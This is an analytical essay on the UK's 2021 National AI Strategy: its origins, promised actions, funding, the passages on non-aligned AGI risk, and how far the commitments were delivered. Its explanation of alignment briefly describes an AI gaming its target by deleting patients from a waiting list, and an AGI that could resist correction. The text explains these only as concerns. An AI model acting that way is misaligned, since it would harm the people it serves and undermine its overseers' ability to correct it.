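# The UK's 2021 National AI Strategy and Its Statement on AGI Risk, in Hindsight

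## What the strategy was and what it promised

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), the country's first, is a ten-year plan for artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers laid it before Parliament on 22 September 2021 as Command Paper 525, a formal statement of policy without the force of law. Kwasi Kwarteng, the Secretary of State for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, and Nadine Dorries, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, signed the forewords. The Office for AI, a unit shared by their two departments, led the work. Most of the strategy is about economic growth: skills, research, data, exports, and rules light enough not to put companies off.

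A sentence near the end of the strategy drew the attention of people who worry about AI risk. In it, the government wrote that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. In *UK's new 10-year National AI Strategy released today*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers quoted that sentence and the ones around it, and one said they had not expected anything so well informed. The press release and launch speech do not mention the subject. In 2023 the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and founded a public institute to test advanced models, and the sentence began to look like either a forerunner of this work or a coincidence. The strategy is also still a reference point for ordinary AI policy. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation that keeps a register of national AI policies, describes the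 British plan of January 2025 as the fullest statement of the country's AI ambitions since the 2021 strategy.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The AI of 2021 was mostly narrower, such as a system that predicted the shapes of proteins or one that filtered spam. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. This is hard because developers train a system towards a measurable target, which is rarely exactly what they care about. If a hospital rewards a program for shortening the waiting list, the program might learn to delete patients from it. With a weak system, somebody notices and fixes the fault. The worry about a non-aligned AGI (now more often called "misaligned") is that a system as capable as its supervisors could pursue the wrong aim competently and resist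 correction. The government used these terms in the strategy without defining them. It defined only AI in general, as machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially when they learn from data how to do them.

### Where the strategy came from

The National AI Strategy's origins go back to the Industrial Strategy of 2017, which named AI and data as one of four "Grand Challenges" for the British economy. In October of that year, the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, later head of AI at Facebook, published a review of how to grow the country's AI industry. The UK government responded in April 2018 with the *AI Sector Deal*, an agreement with companies and universities.

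Ministers advertised the deal as worth nearly £1 billion. It comprised up to £603 million of newly allocated money from government, industry and academia, and up to £342 million from existing budgets. UKAuthority's *New document highlights £1 billion funding to promote development of artificial intelligence* put the new public money for research at a little over £300 million, which was roughly a third of the headline figure but could later be checked.

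The deal also created the Office for AI and the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that began work in 2019 and met four times a year to advise the government. According to the UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021), Tabitha Goldstaub chaired the Council, Hall was its champion for skills, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of the London AI company DeepMind, advised the Office for AI.

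In January 2021 the UK AI Council published its *AI Roadmap*, drawing on its members and more than 100 other experts. It made 16 recommendations, including long-term funding for the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for AI and data science), a ten-year programme of advanced training, basic AI literacy for everyone, and wider use of AI in health care and defence. The call for a national strategy appears above the list rather than in it. The Council argued that the government could not do everything at once and needed a strategy to set priorities and a timetable. Its first message was that Britain should "double down" on its recent investment in AI and keep scaling up for a decade or more, and it pointed to Germany's €3.1 billion up to 2025 and France's €1.5 billion up to 2022. Its second was that government should plan for the next 10 to 50 years and be ready for disruption.

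The strategy followed eight months later. *The National AI Strategy*, a commentary from the University of Birmingham, judged that the earlier recommendations had mostly survived intact and that the strategy felt driven more by the AI community than by politicians. The timing of the launch gives some support to the second point, since Chris Philp had been technology minister for only about a week when he presented the strategy in *Minister Chris Philp's speech at the AI Summit*. He credited the AI Council and the "hundreds of organisations and individuals" whom the Office for AI had consulted.

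### Assumptions, goals and pillars

The plan rests on three assumptions about the decade to 2031. The first is that progress in AI depends on access to people, data, computing power ("compute") and finance, and that countries compete hard for all four. The second is that AI will become mainstream in much of the economy, but some regions and industries will miss out unless the government acts. The third is that regulation will have to keep pace with a fast-changing technology.

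In the strategy, the government set itself three goals. It wanted significant growth in the number and type of AI discoveries that British organisations make and exploit at home, the highest possible economic and productivity growth from AI, and the most trusted and "pro-innovation" system of AI governance in the world. None of these goals has a number or a baseline, so readers can't tell from the text alone whether Britain has met them.

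The strategy has three pillars: investing in what the AI sector needs, spreading AI's benefits to all sectors and regions, and governing AI. Each pillar responds to one of the strategy's assumptions.

### The promises and their deadlines

A summary table near the front sorts the promised actions by pillar and by date. The count comes to 39.

| Pillar | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | 12 months and beyond | Total |
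|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 3 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Spread of benefits | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Governance | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 10 | 15 | 14 | 39 |

Under the strategy's investment chapter, the Office for AI and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, had six months to publish a review of the country's compute needs. The government conceded in the same chapter that British infrastructure seemed to lag behind that of the US, China, Japan and Germany, but it promised only to study the problem. New visa routes for skilled researchers and founders had the same six-month deadline. The commitments for 12 months and beyond, which had no end date, included a review of semiconductor supply chains and a National AI Research and Innovation Programme, meant to join up funding that UKRI's research councils had handed out separately by discipline.

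For the second pillar, the Intellectual Property Office was to open a consultation on copyright and patents before the end of 2021, including whether to make it easier for developers to use copyrighted material. The Ministry of Defence was to publish a Defence AI Strategy within three months, detailing a new Defence AI Centre. The health service's AI Lab would start consulting on a draft strategy for health and social care in 2021 and launch the finished version in early 2022. The Office for AI and UKRI would also start a programme, with no closing date, for industries with high potential and little AI. *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, the UK government's launch press release, gave energy and farming as examples.

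The main promise on governance was a White Paper, a formal statement of proposed policy, due in early 2022. Since 2018 the government's position had been that Britain needed no general AI law because existing regulators could handle AI in their own sectors. In the White Paper, it would weigh that position against two alternatives: removing some existing rules, or adding principles that applied across all sectors. The government also planned to pilot an AI Standards Hub within six months to coordinate British work on international technical standards. Its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would publish a roadmap within three months for "assurance", meaning the auditing and certification of AI systems. Two of the 12 governance actions concerned long-term safety and catastrophic risk.

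The law firm CMS complained in its paper *National AI Strategy* that most of the commitments had no deadline and that people might read the strategy as a "to-do list". The first complaint seems a little harsh, since 25 of the 39 actions fall in bands with an end date. But several of those 25 only commit the government to "support" or "consider" something, so their dates mean little. The firmest promises are the eight that begin with the word "publish", all due within six months, because anyone can check whether a document has come out, though a government could keep all eight and change very little.

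The deadlines are also less firm than they look in the table. In the web edition of the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), the middle band reads "next 6-12 months", which gives officials up to twice as long for 15 of the actions. That edition's table has 38 entries because it omits a promise to work through international bodies on AI governance. The PDF edition contradicts itself on one date. Its main text commits the government to report on funding for AI companies in autumn 2022, about a year after publication, but its table puts that evaluation within six months. Each chapter also ends with its own list of actions, and the 29 actions in these lists do not match the table either. For example, the copyright consultation appears in the table but not in the list for its pillar. Any scorecard of the strategy therefore depends somewhat on which list the scorer uses.

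### The money

The largest sum in the strategy, £2.3 billion, was past spending. The government wrote that it had invested more than that amount in AI since 2014, and Philp told the launch audience that it covered "the last seven years". According to a note in the UK government's web edition, the accompanying list of investments is incomplete and leaves out defence. The listed items with stated amounts come to about £1.19 billion, roughly half the total. The largest are £372 million that the state-owned British Business Bank had put into AI companies, £250 million for the health service's AI Lab and £250 million for self-driving and connected vehicles. The vehicle funding is probably the same £250 million that ministers had announced alongside the Sector Deal three years earlier.

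The strategy appears to have contained no new money. The sums it cites belong to schemes that ministers had already launched or announced, and according to the University of Birmingham commentary, it "does not announce any new investments". CMS could not tell what level of funding the government had in mind and hoped that the spending review on 27 October, five weeks later, would make this clearer. The timing is probably much of the reason for the lack of new money, since departments seldom commit funds just before the Treasury settles their budgets. At the Conservative Party conference in October, the Chancellor separately announced 2,000 scholarships for master's courses in AI and a doubling of the number of Turing awards for leading researchers. But nobody seems to have published a budget for the strategy itself. The OECD's *National AI Strategy* (2025), the entry in its policy register,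 still lists budget information as "Not available".

Later official totals don't show clearly how much the strategy changed government spending on AI. In December 2023 the science minister Andrew Griffith put that spending at more than £2.5 billion over the past decade, according to PublicTechnology's *Government has spent £2.5bn on AI in past decade* (2023). Compared with the 2021 total of £2.3 billion, this would suggest that spending slowed from around £330 million a year to perhaps £100 million. But both totals are minimums, and officials may have counted different things, so the comparison is weak evidence. It gives no sign of the doubling down that the AI Council had asked for.

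### Who was to check

The strategy had no budget and no numerical goals, so much depended on what the government would publish afterwards. The strategy promised "detailed and measurable plans" for the first stage before the end of 2021, although its closing chapter says only "in the near future". Dorries told MPs in a written statement, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (UK Parliament, 2021), that the Office for AI would publish an "execution and monitoring plan". The government also promised to publish quantitative indicators at regular intervals so that outsiders could follow progress and hold it to account, but it did not say what the indicators would measure.

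The Office for AI led the work on the strategy and was also responsible for delivering it and monitoring the results. The outside check was the AI Council, which was to hold ministers to the actions in the strategy and whose role the government said it would "renew and strengthen". The Council was independent and its members knew the field, but it could only advise. It had also called for the strategy and helped to shape it, and the Office for AI was its secretariat. An auditor independent of both bodies, or a duty to report to Parliament every year, would have been a stronger check, but the strategy provides for neither.

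In July 2022, the UK government published its plan for carrying out the strategy, the *National AI Strategy AI Action Plan*. The government kept the £2.3 billion figure unchanged and promised to update the plan every year. According to the OECD entry, the strategy has been evaluated, but the results are not public.

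## What the strategy said about AGI and where the ideas came from

The government discussed AGI in two places in the strategy. "The longer term", a subsection near the start, is about how far to trust predictions about AI. "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", the last topic of the governance pillar, contains the sentence on non-aligned AGI. The two passages total about 600 words in a document of more than 60 pages.

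### The two passages

The UK government began the section "The longer term" with a warning about forecasts. Since the 1950s, waves of hype had given way to "AI winters", when interest collapsed, and the promised breakthroughs had always stayed "about 20 years away". The government conceded that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but added that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". Its "first focus" would be the economic and social effects of existing systems. But it also took the "firm stance" that it was "critical to watch" how the technology evolved, to take the possibility of AGI seriously, and to "actively direct" AI in a peaceful, human-aligned direction.

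Most of this was easy to promise, because a government can watch a technology and take a possibility seriously with almost no effort. Directing AI towards human aims was much harder, because alignment was an unsolved problem. The nearest the strategy comes to a plan for doing this is a remark, much later in the document, that UKRI's new research programme would support safety through its "emphasis on AI theory".

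The subsection then returns to nearer-term concerns. The government wrote that "long before any system 'wakes up'", AI could change the world as much as the car or the internet had. The phrase "wakes up" is misleading about the alignment problem, since a system doesn't need to be conscious to be misaligned.

Footnotes in the UK government's web edition give three sources for this. One is a 2016 article in *Technology Review*, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". Another is *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which officials cited for the claim that the concern was not fringe. Russell also co-wrote the magazine article, so the evidence for how widely researchers shared the worry comes largely from one very prominent researcher. The third source, cited for the words about a human-aligned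 direction, is a 2021 paper by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It is mainly about the ethics of using AI in national security, and it supports the sentence less than the other two would have.

The later passage is blunter. Its opening sentence, on non-aligned AGI, contains no qualification. The next sentence turns to risks "here and now", such as deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes, and attacks on critical infrastructure. Looking further ahead, the government wanted to protect the country from both "bad actors using AI" and "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". Catching criminals and hostile states doesn't protect against a system that is dangerous even in the hands of well-meaning people. The passage ends with a promise to consider "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue".

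The government did not give a date for AGI or a probability of disaster in either passage. It also did not explain what taking the risk seriously would require of anyone, so the actions attached to the sentence matter more than the sentence itself.

### The safety actions

There are four of them:

- Set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning, meaning organised watching for developments that may matter to policy later, to make the government more aware of AI safety.
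- Coordinate "cross-government processes" to assess long-term AI safety and risks accurately. The Office for AI would do this, and the work would include evaluating technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure.
- Monitor progress in AI in a "more precise and timely" way.
- Work with national security bodies, defence and leading researchers on catastrophic risks.

Of these commitments, only the horizon scanning and the work on catastrophic risks appear in the summary table at the front of the strategy, which sets the timetable. Horizon scanning is in the six-month band, and the work on catastrophic risks is in the band for 12 months and beyond. The strategy doesn't mention horizon scanning anywhere else. The cross-government assessment is in the main text and in the governance chapter's list of actions, but not in the table. The promise about monitoring is in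 neither the table nor the chapter's list, and the government said only that it "will work to do so".

The strategy words its action on catastrophic risks in two ways. In the table, the aim is to understand "what public sector actions can safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". In the governance chapter's list, it is to understand "how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Preventing a catastrophe is more ambitious than mitigating one, and the list also omits the aim of advancing AI. These may be two drafts that nobody reconciled. Both versions commit the government only to understanding something, so a department could fairly claim to have kept either one after a few meetings with academics.

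None of the four has a budget, a named official or a criterion for completion. The cross-government assessment at least has a responsible body. The government did not specify which department would do the horizon scanning, how many people it would need, or who would read the results.

### What kind of AI the drafters had in mind

By the time the strategy came out, the American company OpenAI had been offering GPT-3 for more than a year. GPT-3 is a large language model, a system trained to predict text, and it could attempt many different tasks from a few written examples. It was an obvious example for a discussion of "more general AI", but the strategy never names it or uses the terms "large language model" or "foundation model". "Language modelling" appears once, alongside vision and speech in a list of the past decade's advances. "Frontier AI", which later became the government's term for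 the most capable models, also appears once, as something UKRI's research programme would help Britain to develop.

Some of these gaps mean little. Researchers at Stanford introduced the term "foundation model" only in August 2021, probably too late for a document published in September. The absence of GPT-3 is more interesting, because officials were willing to name other systems. They gave a box to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and praised the chips of the Bristol company Graphcore. Both are British achievements, and the strategy was partly an advertisement for British AI, so an American model did not fit naturally.

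The government's comments on compute are a better clue. It recognised that computing power had driven many of the decade's breakthroughs, and it worried about the gap between large companies and academic researchers. Yet it treated compute as a question of competitiveness and security, and never connected the growing scale of models with the arrival of AGI. In the safety passage, it wrote of AI that "becomes more general" and spreads to more domains, but did not explain how this would happen. The drafters seem to have taken general AI seriously without a view of how it might come about. That is defensible as caution, but it gave the officials who were supposed to monitor progress no indication of what to measure.

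### A change since 2018

Three years earlier, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had been much more dismissive in its report *AI in the UK* (2018), which drew on 223 written submissions and 57 witnesses. The committee had discussed "superintelligent machines which far surpass our own cognitive abilities", but judged that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". It described the real opportunities and risks as "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It restricted the rest of the report to narrow AI because it saw "little to no progress" towards AGI, citing one submission, by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge.

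The Entrepreneurs Network, a think tank, responded the same week with *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), which objected to the omission of superintelligence and mocked the idea that only a fantasist would fear it.

In 2021, the government still cited the committee to defend its own position on regulation, quoting the peers' view that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate. It did not adopt their view of AGI. The two positions on AGI are closer than the quotations suggest, since both put existing systems first, though ministers now thought AGI worth some official attention as well.

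This is a shift in official British opinion, although a parliamentary committee does not speak for the government. Judging whether Britain was ahead of other countries would require reading their strategies just as closely.

Views in the Lords have changed considerably since then. In a debate on 8 January 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker argued that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "the global priority". According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the government said in reply to a question in the House that month that experts still debated whether superintelligence was achievable, but that the AI Security Institute's work on emerging risks would include "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence".

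### The claim that *Future Proof* shaped the text

Some people in the effective altruism movement credit the AGI passages to *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank on extreme risks, published the report in June 2021, 16 weeks before the strategy. The report proposed ways for the government to prepare for engineered pandemics, dangerous AI and other threats that could kill a large part of humanity. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Jess Whittlestone, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, who all worked on AI policy, contributed to the AI chapter.

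In that chapter, Ord and colleagues argued that even existing AI could contribute to extreme risks through misuse, accidents, and gradual changes to political and economic structures. They said a human-level AI "not aligned with human objectives and values" would itself be an extreme risk, and cited a survey in which the median scientist expected human-level AI by 2040. They rated the government's attention to AI as "amber", meaning it had given the subject some attention, but a limited amount, and gave yearly costs for several of their proposals.

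| Proposal in *Future Proof* | Cost per year | Closest commitment in the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Track AI progress and anticipate its effects | £600,000 | Horizon scanning and closer monitoring |
| Bring technical AI experts into government | £1.5 million | Evaluate technical expertise in government |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command and control | Not given | None |
| Stress-test AI systems throughout their lifetime | £200,000 | None directly, though the assurance roadmap is related |
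| Revise the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons | Not given | None directly, though the ministry would publish its approach to AI |
| Provide free compute for beneficial uses and safety research | £35 million | Review national compute needs and evaluate the value of research infrastructure |
| Fund more technical research on AI safety | Not given | A remark that the research programme would support safety |

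The match is closest on progress tracking. Ord and colleagues wanted either a new body, perhaps inside the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation or the Alan Turing Institute, or a larger budget for the Centre's existing monitoring. The government accepted the need for tracking but included neither the new body nor the larger budget. On expertise, they had proposed technical posts in named departments, a fund for salaries, and a scheme modelled on TechCongress, an American programme that brings technologists into Congress. The government committed instead to evaluating its existing expertise. The think tank also wanted a pool of computing power that safety researchers could use for free, but ministers offered a study of the country's computing needs.

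So the strategy kept several of the proposed subjects but left out the funding and the mechanisms for acting on them. Cost alone can't explain this, at least for the cheaper proposals. Progress tracking and the scheme for experts would together have cost £2.1 million a year, less than 1% of the government's average yearly spending on AI. The approaching spending review is a more likely reason.

There is a decent circumstantial case that *Future Proof* was the source. Ord and colleagues wrote that they wanted extreme risks included in the government's "upcoming AI strategy", and the strategy included them. The report also got some publicity when Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended it as required reading for leaders around the world.

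The most suggestive detail is the government's promise, in the action on long-term risk, to evaluate "technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure". Research infrastructure is an odd thing to find in an assessment of AI risk, but it makes more sense if the drafter had in mind a proposal like the compute pool, which is based on the idea that safety research requires access to computing power. Expertise and infrastructure also correspond to the two most expensive AI proposals in *Future Proof*.

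However, none of the strategy's more than 50 footnotes cites *Future Proof*. The ideas were also available elsewhere. As Ord and colleagues themselves noted, an American commission had recently recommended subsidised compute for researchers, and the UK's own Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, earlier in 2021, had called for attention to "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats". The AI Council had already urged ministers to plan decades ahead, and Demis Hassabis, who advised the Office for AI, ran a company that was trying to build AGI.

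The wording also does not settle whether the strategy drew on *Future Proof*. *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021), from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked at Oxford, listed "unaligned general artificial intelligence" among the extreme risks, which is about as close to the strategy's phrase as anything in *Future Proof*. People working on these questions in Oxford and Cambridge had used such language for years. Ord had also advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, so his ideas could have reached officials through conversation rather than through *Future Proof*.

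There appears to be no public testimony, from officials or from the CLTR, by anyone who drafted the passages. Such testimony would be much better evidence than any of this. Those who credit the report tend to cite the AGI passage itself as their example, which is circular because the passage's origin is what they are trying to explain. *Future Proof* was probably one of several influences on the choice of safety actions. The case that it led to the AGI sentence is weaker, because many other people could have suggested that sentence.

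### First reactions

Ord responded to the strategy in a joint statement with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. They found it "particularly pleasing" that the government had recognised the need for rigorous thinking about longer-term challenges, and credited it with "taking a leadership position". They did not claim to have contributed to the strategy's text. They also said the government "must now back up these commitments with required funding in the upcoming Spending Review".

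Their summary of those commitments was generous, since it included "boosting compute capacity for academics" when the government had promised only a study. But they immediately saw that the main weakness was the lack of money. In February 2022, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Angus Mercer of the CLTR published the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk paper *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*. The paper linked to the AI strategy but still sent readers to *Future Proof* for "costed, actionable recommendations" on AI.

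A common objection to official statements about AGI is that they distract from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions about jobs or benefits. The Lords committee's preference for focusing on "mundane" risks was an early version of this objection. The government partly answered it in the strategy by accepting a responsibility "to not only look at the extreme risks" of AGI but also at threats the country already faced. Ord and colleagues gave a better answer by arguing that the immediate and long-term risks overlap. Putting unreliable AI into power grids or weapons is already dangerous, and research that would make today's systems more robust and easier to inspect is also research on the long-term problem.

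The objection is strongest where money or officials' time is scarce, as in a small unit like the Office for AI. It has little force here because the AGI passages came with no funding and few actions, and most of the governance chapter is about regulation, technical standards, bias and transparency. It is hard to see what present-day work the AGI passages could have displaced.

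## How far the commitments were delivered

The main official account of delivery is the AI Action Plan of July 2022, in which ministers assessed their own work and which the government intended as a showcase. Most entries have no date, many do not correspond to anything in the strategy, and none mentions a missed deadline. For example, the government had promised to publish a review of the country's compute needs within six months. Ten months later, the plan listed as progress that a department had launched a review, without mentioning that it was late.

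The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) is better evidence, because the office audits public spending for Parliament and is independent of ministers. The report covers only AI in public services, so it tests just one of the strategy's aims, that the public sector should set an example of safe and ethical use. The auditors found that the government had "lacked a coherent plan" for this aim, with no clear accountabilities, implementation plan or performance metrics. Of the 87 public bodies that answered their survey, 37% had deployed AI and 21% had a strategy for it.

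The table below takes 11 commitments and counts deadlines from 22 September 2021, using the stricter dates of the PDF edition.

| Commitment | Promised for | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assurance roadmap | December 2021 | Came out in December 2021 | On time |
| Consultation on copyright and patents | End of 2021 | Opened in October 2021; ministers later abandoned the copyright exception that came out of it | On time, but result dropped |
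| Defence AI Strategy | December 2021 | Came out in June 2022 | Late |
| Plan for carrying out the strategy | End of 2021 | Came out in July 2022 | Late |
| Analysis of algorithmic transparency, leading to a standard | March 2022 | Standard came out in November 2021 | On time, but little used |
| Pilot of an AI Standards Hub | March 2022 | Announced in January 2022 | On time |
| Compute review | March 2022 | Came out in March 2023 | Late |
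| White Paper on regulation | Early 2022 | Came out in March 2023 | Late |
| National AI Research and Innovation Programme | No end date | The 2022 Action Plan lists separate grants, but no programme of this name | Unclear |
| Quantitative indicators of progress | "Regular intervals" | Still in development in July 2022; figures on the size of the AI industry followed in 2023 | Changed |
| A renewed and stronger AI Council | No date | Last met in June 2023 | Dropped |

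The commitments delivered on time were fairly small: a roadmap, a consultation, a standard and a pilot. The compute review and the White Paper, on which later spending and law would depend, were each about a year late.

Meeting a deadline also did not ensure that a commitment had much effect. The algorithmic transparency standard gives public bodies a common format for explaining which algorithmic tools they use. The Cabinet Office had promised only an analysis by March 2022, but it published the standard four months before that deadline. An adviser to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation told The Record in 2023 that central government had not adopted it extensively. The National Audit Office likewise found that it was "not widely used", a month after ministers announced they would make it mandatory for departments.

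The copyright consultation had even less effect. It led the government to propose an exception that would have let developers copy protected works without the owners' permission for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of material. The government listed the proposal among its achievements in July 2022, but dropped it in early 2023 after musicians, publishers and other rights holders objected.

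### Compute

An independent panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, wrote the compute review in place of the Office for AI and UKRI. The web page for the UK government's *Independent Review of the Future of Compute* (2022) went up on 13 June 2022, and the report was published on 6 March 2023. According to Tech Monitor, the panel asked for a national AI research resource by summer 2023, with 3,000 top-grade AI chips that year, and for "full exascale capability by 2026". An exascale computer performs a billion billion calculations a second.

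In that month's Budget, the Chancellor announced around £900 million for an exascale machine, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge AI expert delivers Future of Compute Review to the UK government*. By the end of 2023, the promises had grown to £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and a further £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a group of machines for researchers and companies. This was far more than anything in the strategy.

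In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved both, as the BBC reported in *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine. Ministers said their predecessors had never allocated the money, and the science secretary, Peter Kyle, told a parliamentary committee that the project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). The Conservatives replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. Both sides could be right, since a department can underspend in one year without having set aside money for a machine that takes several years to build. Coveney and Highfield (2024), in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, blamed the lack of a long-term vision that could survive a change of politicians, which a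 ten-year strategy should have supplied.

The government later restored funding for compute. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on a later plan, lists £2 billion for compute up to 2030 and £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. An earlier £250 million had paid for two machines, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips, well above the panel's 3,000, but it didn't fully open until July 2025. The government's accompanying infographic puts AI compute capacity at 21 exaFLOPs in 2025, up from 2 the year before, with a target of 420 for 2030. AI capacity is usually measured in less precise calculations than those that define exascale, so these figures don't mean that Britain has an exascale computer.

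The Edinburgh supercomputer will miss the panel's date. On 22 September 2026, exactly five years after the strategy was published, *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026), from the university's supercomputing centre, EPCC, reported that a minister had signed the steel beam completing the building's frame.

The finished machines seem to work well. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an evaluation by the consultants London Economics, who called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable". They counted 414 projects from 43 universities, and about two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. This evidence is favourable but not strong, because the government commissioned the evaluation and users rated their own results. Capacity was sufficient during the period studied, but the consultants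 saw early signs that demand was reaching the limits of that capacity.

A companion forecast from the consultancy Technopolis is harder to believe. As Salmon reports it, the forecast is for British demand for AI compute to grow from 33–40 billion chip-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The current figure equals about four million top-grade chips running continuously, or several hundred times the number in Isambard-AI. Rapid growth is plausible, but the totals need more support.

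The strategy deserves some credit for all this, because the review it promised led directly to the funding in the 2023 Budget. Its influence on decisions after August 2024 is much harder to see.

### Regulation

The White Paper's deadline slipped twice. In July 2022, the Office for AI published a shorter policy paper instead, and the UK government postponed the White Paper until "towards the end of the year". It came out in March 2023.

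The policy paper proposed that existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, would apply a common set of principles in their own sectors, and that Parliament would pass no general AI law. The White Paper kept this design, with five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. Ministers had thus chosen cross-sector principles, one of the options in the strategy, but in a mild form. The principles had no legal force at first, though ministers said they might later require regulators to take account of them. The White Paper also proposed central government functions to watch for risks that fell between regulators.

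This design suits an AI product with one clear use, such as a program that reads X-rays. It suits foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, less well, because one model can be used in every regulator's sector without being any regulator's responsibility. The White Paper acknowledged this difficulty but called specific regulatory action on such models "premature".

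The decision not to legislate on foundation models in early 2023 is easier to defend as a temporary position than as a permanent one, and ministers did not present it as permanent. The technology was changing month by month, and a law drafted then might well have aged badly. The AI Council had warned ministers about these models three months before the decision, but its later paper described that warning as a call for rapid action "to identify the policy implications of foundation models", which stops short of a call to regulate.

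Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In December 2026 Britain still had neither those rules nor a general AI law. Ministers have instead worked through the regulators. The government reported in January 2026 that it had given them strategic guidance and set up two funds worth a total of £12.5 million. It had also asked for evidence on a cross-economy "sandbox", in which companies could test, under supervision, products that current rules hinder.

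In the strategy, the government promised a White Paper, not a law, and it delivered the White Paper about a year late. The sector-by-sector approach it defended in 2021 has outlasted four prime ministers.

### The safety actions up to March 2023

The 2022 Action Plan does not mention AGI or any of the strategy's four safety actions, which include horizon scanning and work on catastrophic risks. Its most closely related entries cover the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block takeovers of AI companies; the Ministry of Defence's approach to safe and responsible AI; and an £8.5 million research programme on AI ethics and regulation.

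Officials may have acted on these commitments without reporting it publicly. Horizon scanning mostly produces internal papers for ministers. Work on catastrophic risks with the security services might well be secret, and it had no end date. A progress report that gives each department a few lines will also leave things out.

But these excuses don't fully explain the omissions. The same document mentioned that GCHQ was developing internal policies on the ethical use of AI, which is about as sensitive as the existence of a horizon-scanning team. A review of technical expertise in government would not have been secret. The horizon scanning was also due by March 2022, and since ministers listed an updated crop map among their AI achievements, they would probably have mentioned the scanning if there had been much to report. Most likely, these actions had low priority and had produced little by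 the summer of 2022.

The other evidence from the period is weak. The terms of reference quoted on the UK government's *AI Council* page already listed "Horizon scan for new AI technologies" as one of the aims, so a minister could have pointed to the Council as a partial answer. But the Council's warning of December 2022 suggests that no working unit had been tracking AI progress since March. If one had, outside advisers should not have needed to urge the government to look into foundation models two and a half years after GPT-3.

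The compute review was an obvious place to take up the strategy's idea that research infrastructure matters for safety. But the Centre for Long-Term Resilience noted that the panel acknowledged the "novel risks" of compute-intensive AI in one short paragraph and made no practical recommendations about them. The think tank was promoting its own proposals, including government oversight of the compute used to build the most capable models, but readers can check its complaint against the review. There is no good public evidence that the government had carried out any of the four actions by March 2023. The Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers announced that spring, could count as late delivery only if it grew out of those actions.

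### What happened to the people in charge

The Office for AI set up a cross-government delivery group to oversee the strategy, but it lasted only until March 2022, six months after the strategy's launch and four months before the first progress report. The National Audit Office found that a replacement, the AI Directors' Policy Board, began work only in October 2023. The UK government also does not seem to have published the yearly updates to the Action Plan. Its page for the plan lists one date, 18 July 2022, and no later edition.

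The AI Council, which was supposed to hold ministers to the strategy, met for the last time on 21 June 2023. The UK government's *AI Council* (2023), a news story from that July, said that members' fixed terms were ending and that a "wider group of expert advisers" would replace them. The fixed terms do not explain why ministers appointed no successors. Individual advisers whom a department consults when it chooses are a weaker check than a standing committee with published minutes. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation lost its advisory board at about the same time. The board's interim chair, Neil Lawrence, who also sat on the AI Council, said that "there was no conversation with me" beforehand, according to Computer Weekly.

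The Office for AI disappeared more gradually. It moved into the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak created in 2023, and became part of the department's AI Policy Directorate. In March 2024 the National Audit Office still listed the directorate as responsible for the strategy, so at least formally it had an owner two and a half years after publication.

DSIT lasted until 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, split its work three ways. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Dunlop called this a mistake because the department had only just recovered from the upheaval of its creation. One argument for the change is that a unit close to the prime minister may have more power over other departments, but Dunlop pointed out that the Government Digital Service had struggled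 to transform public services from the Cabinet Office, which is also at the centre of government.

### A new plan in 2025

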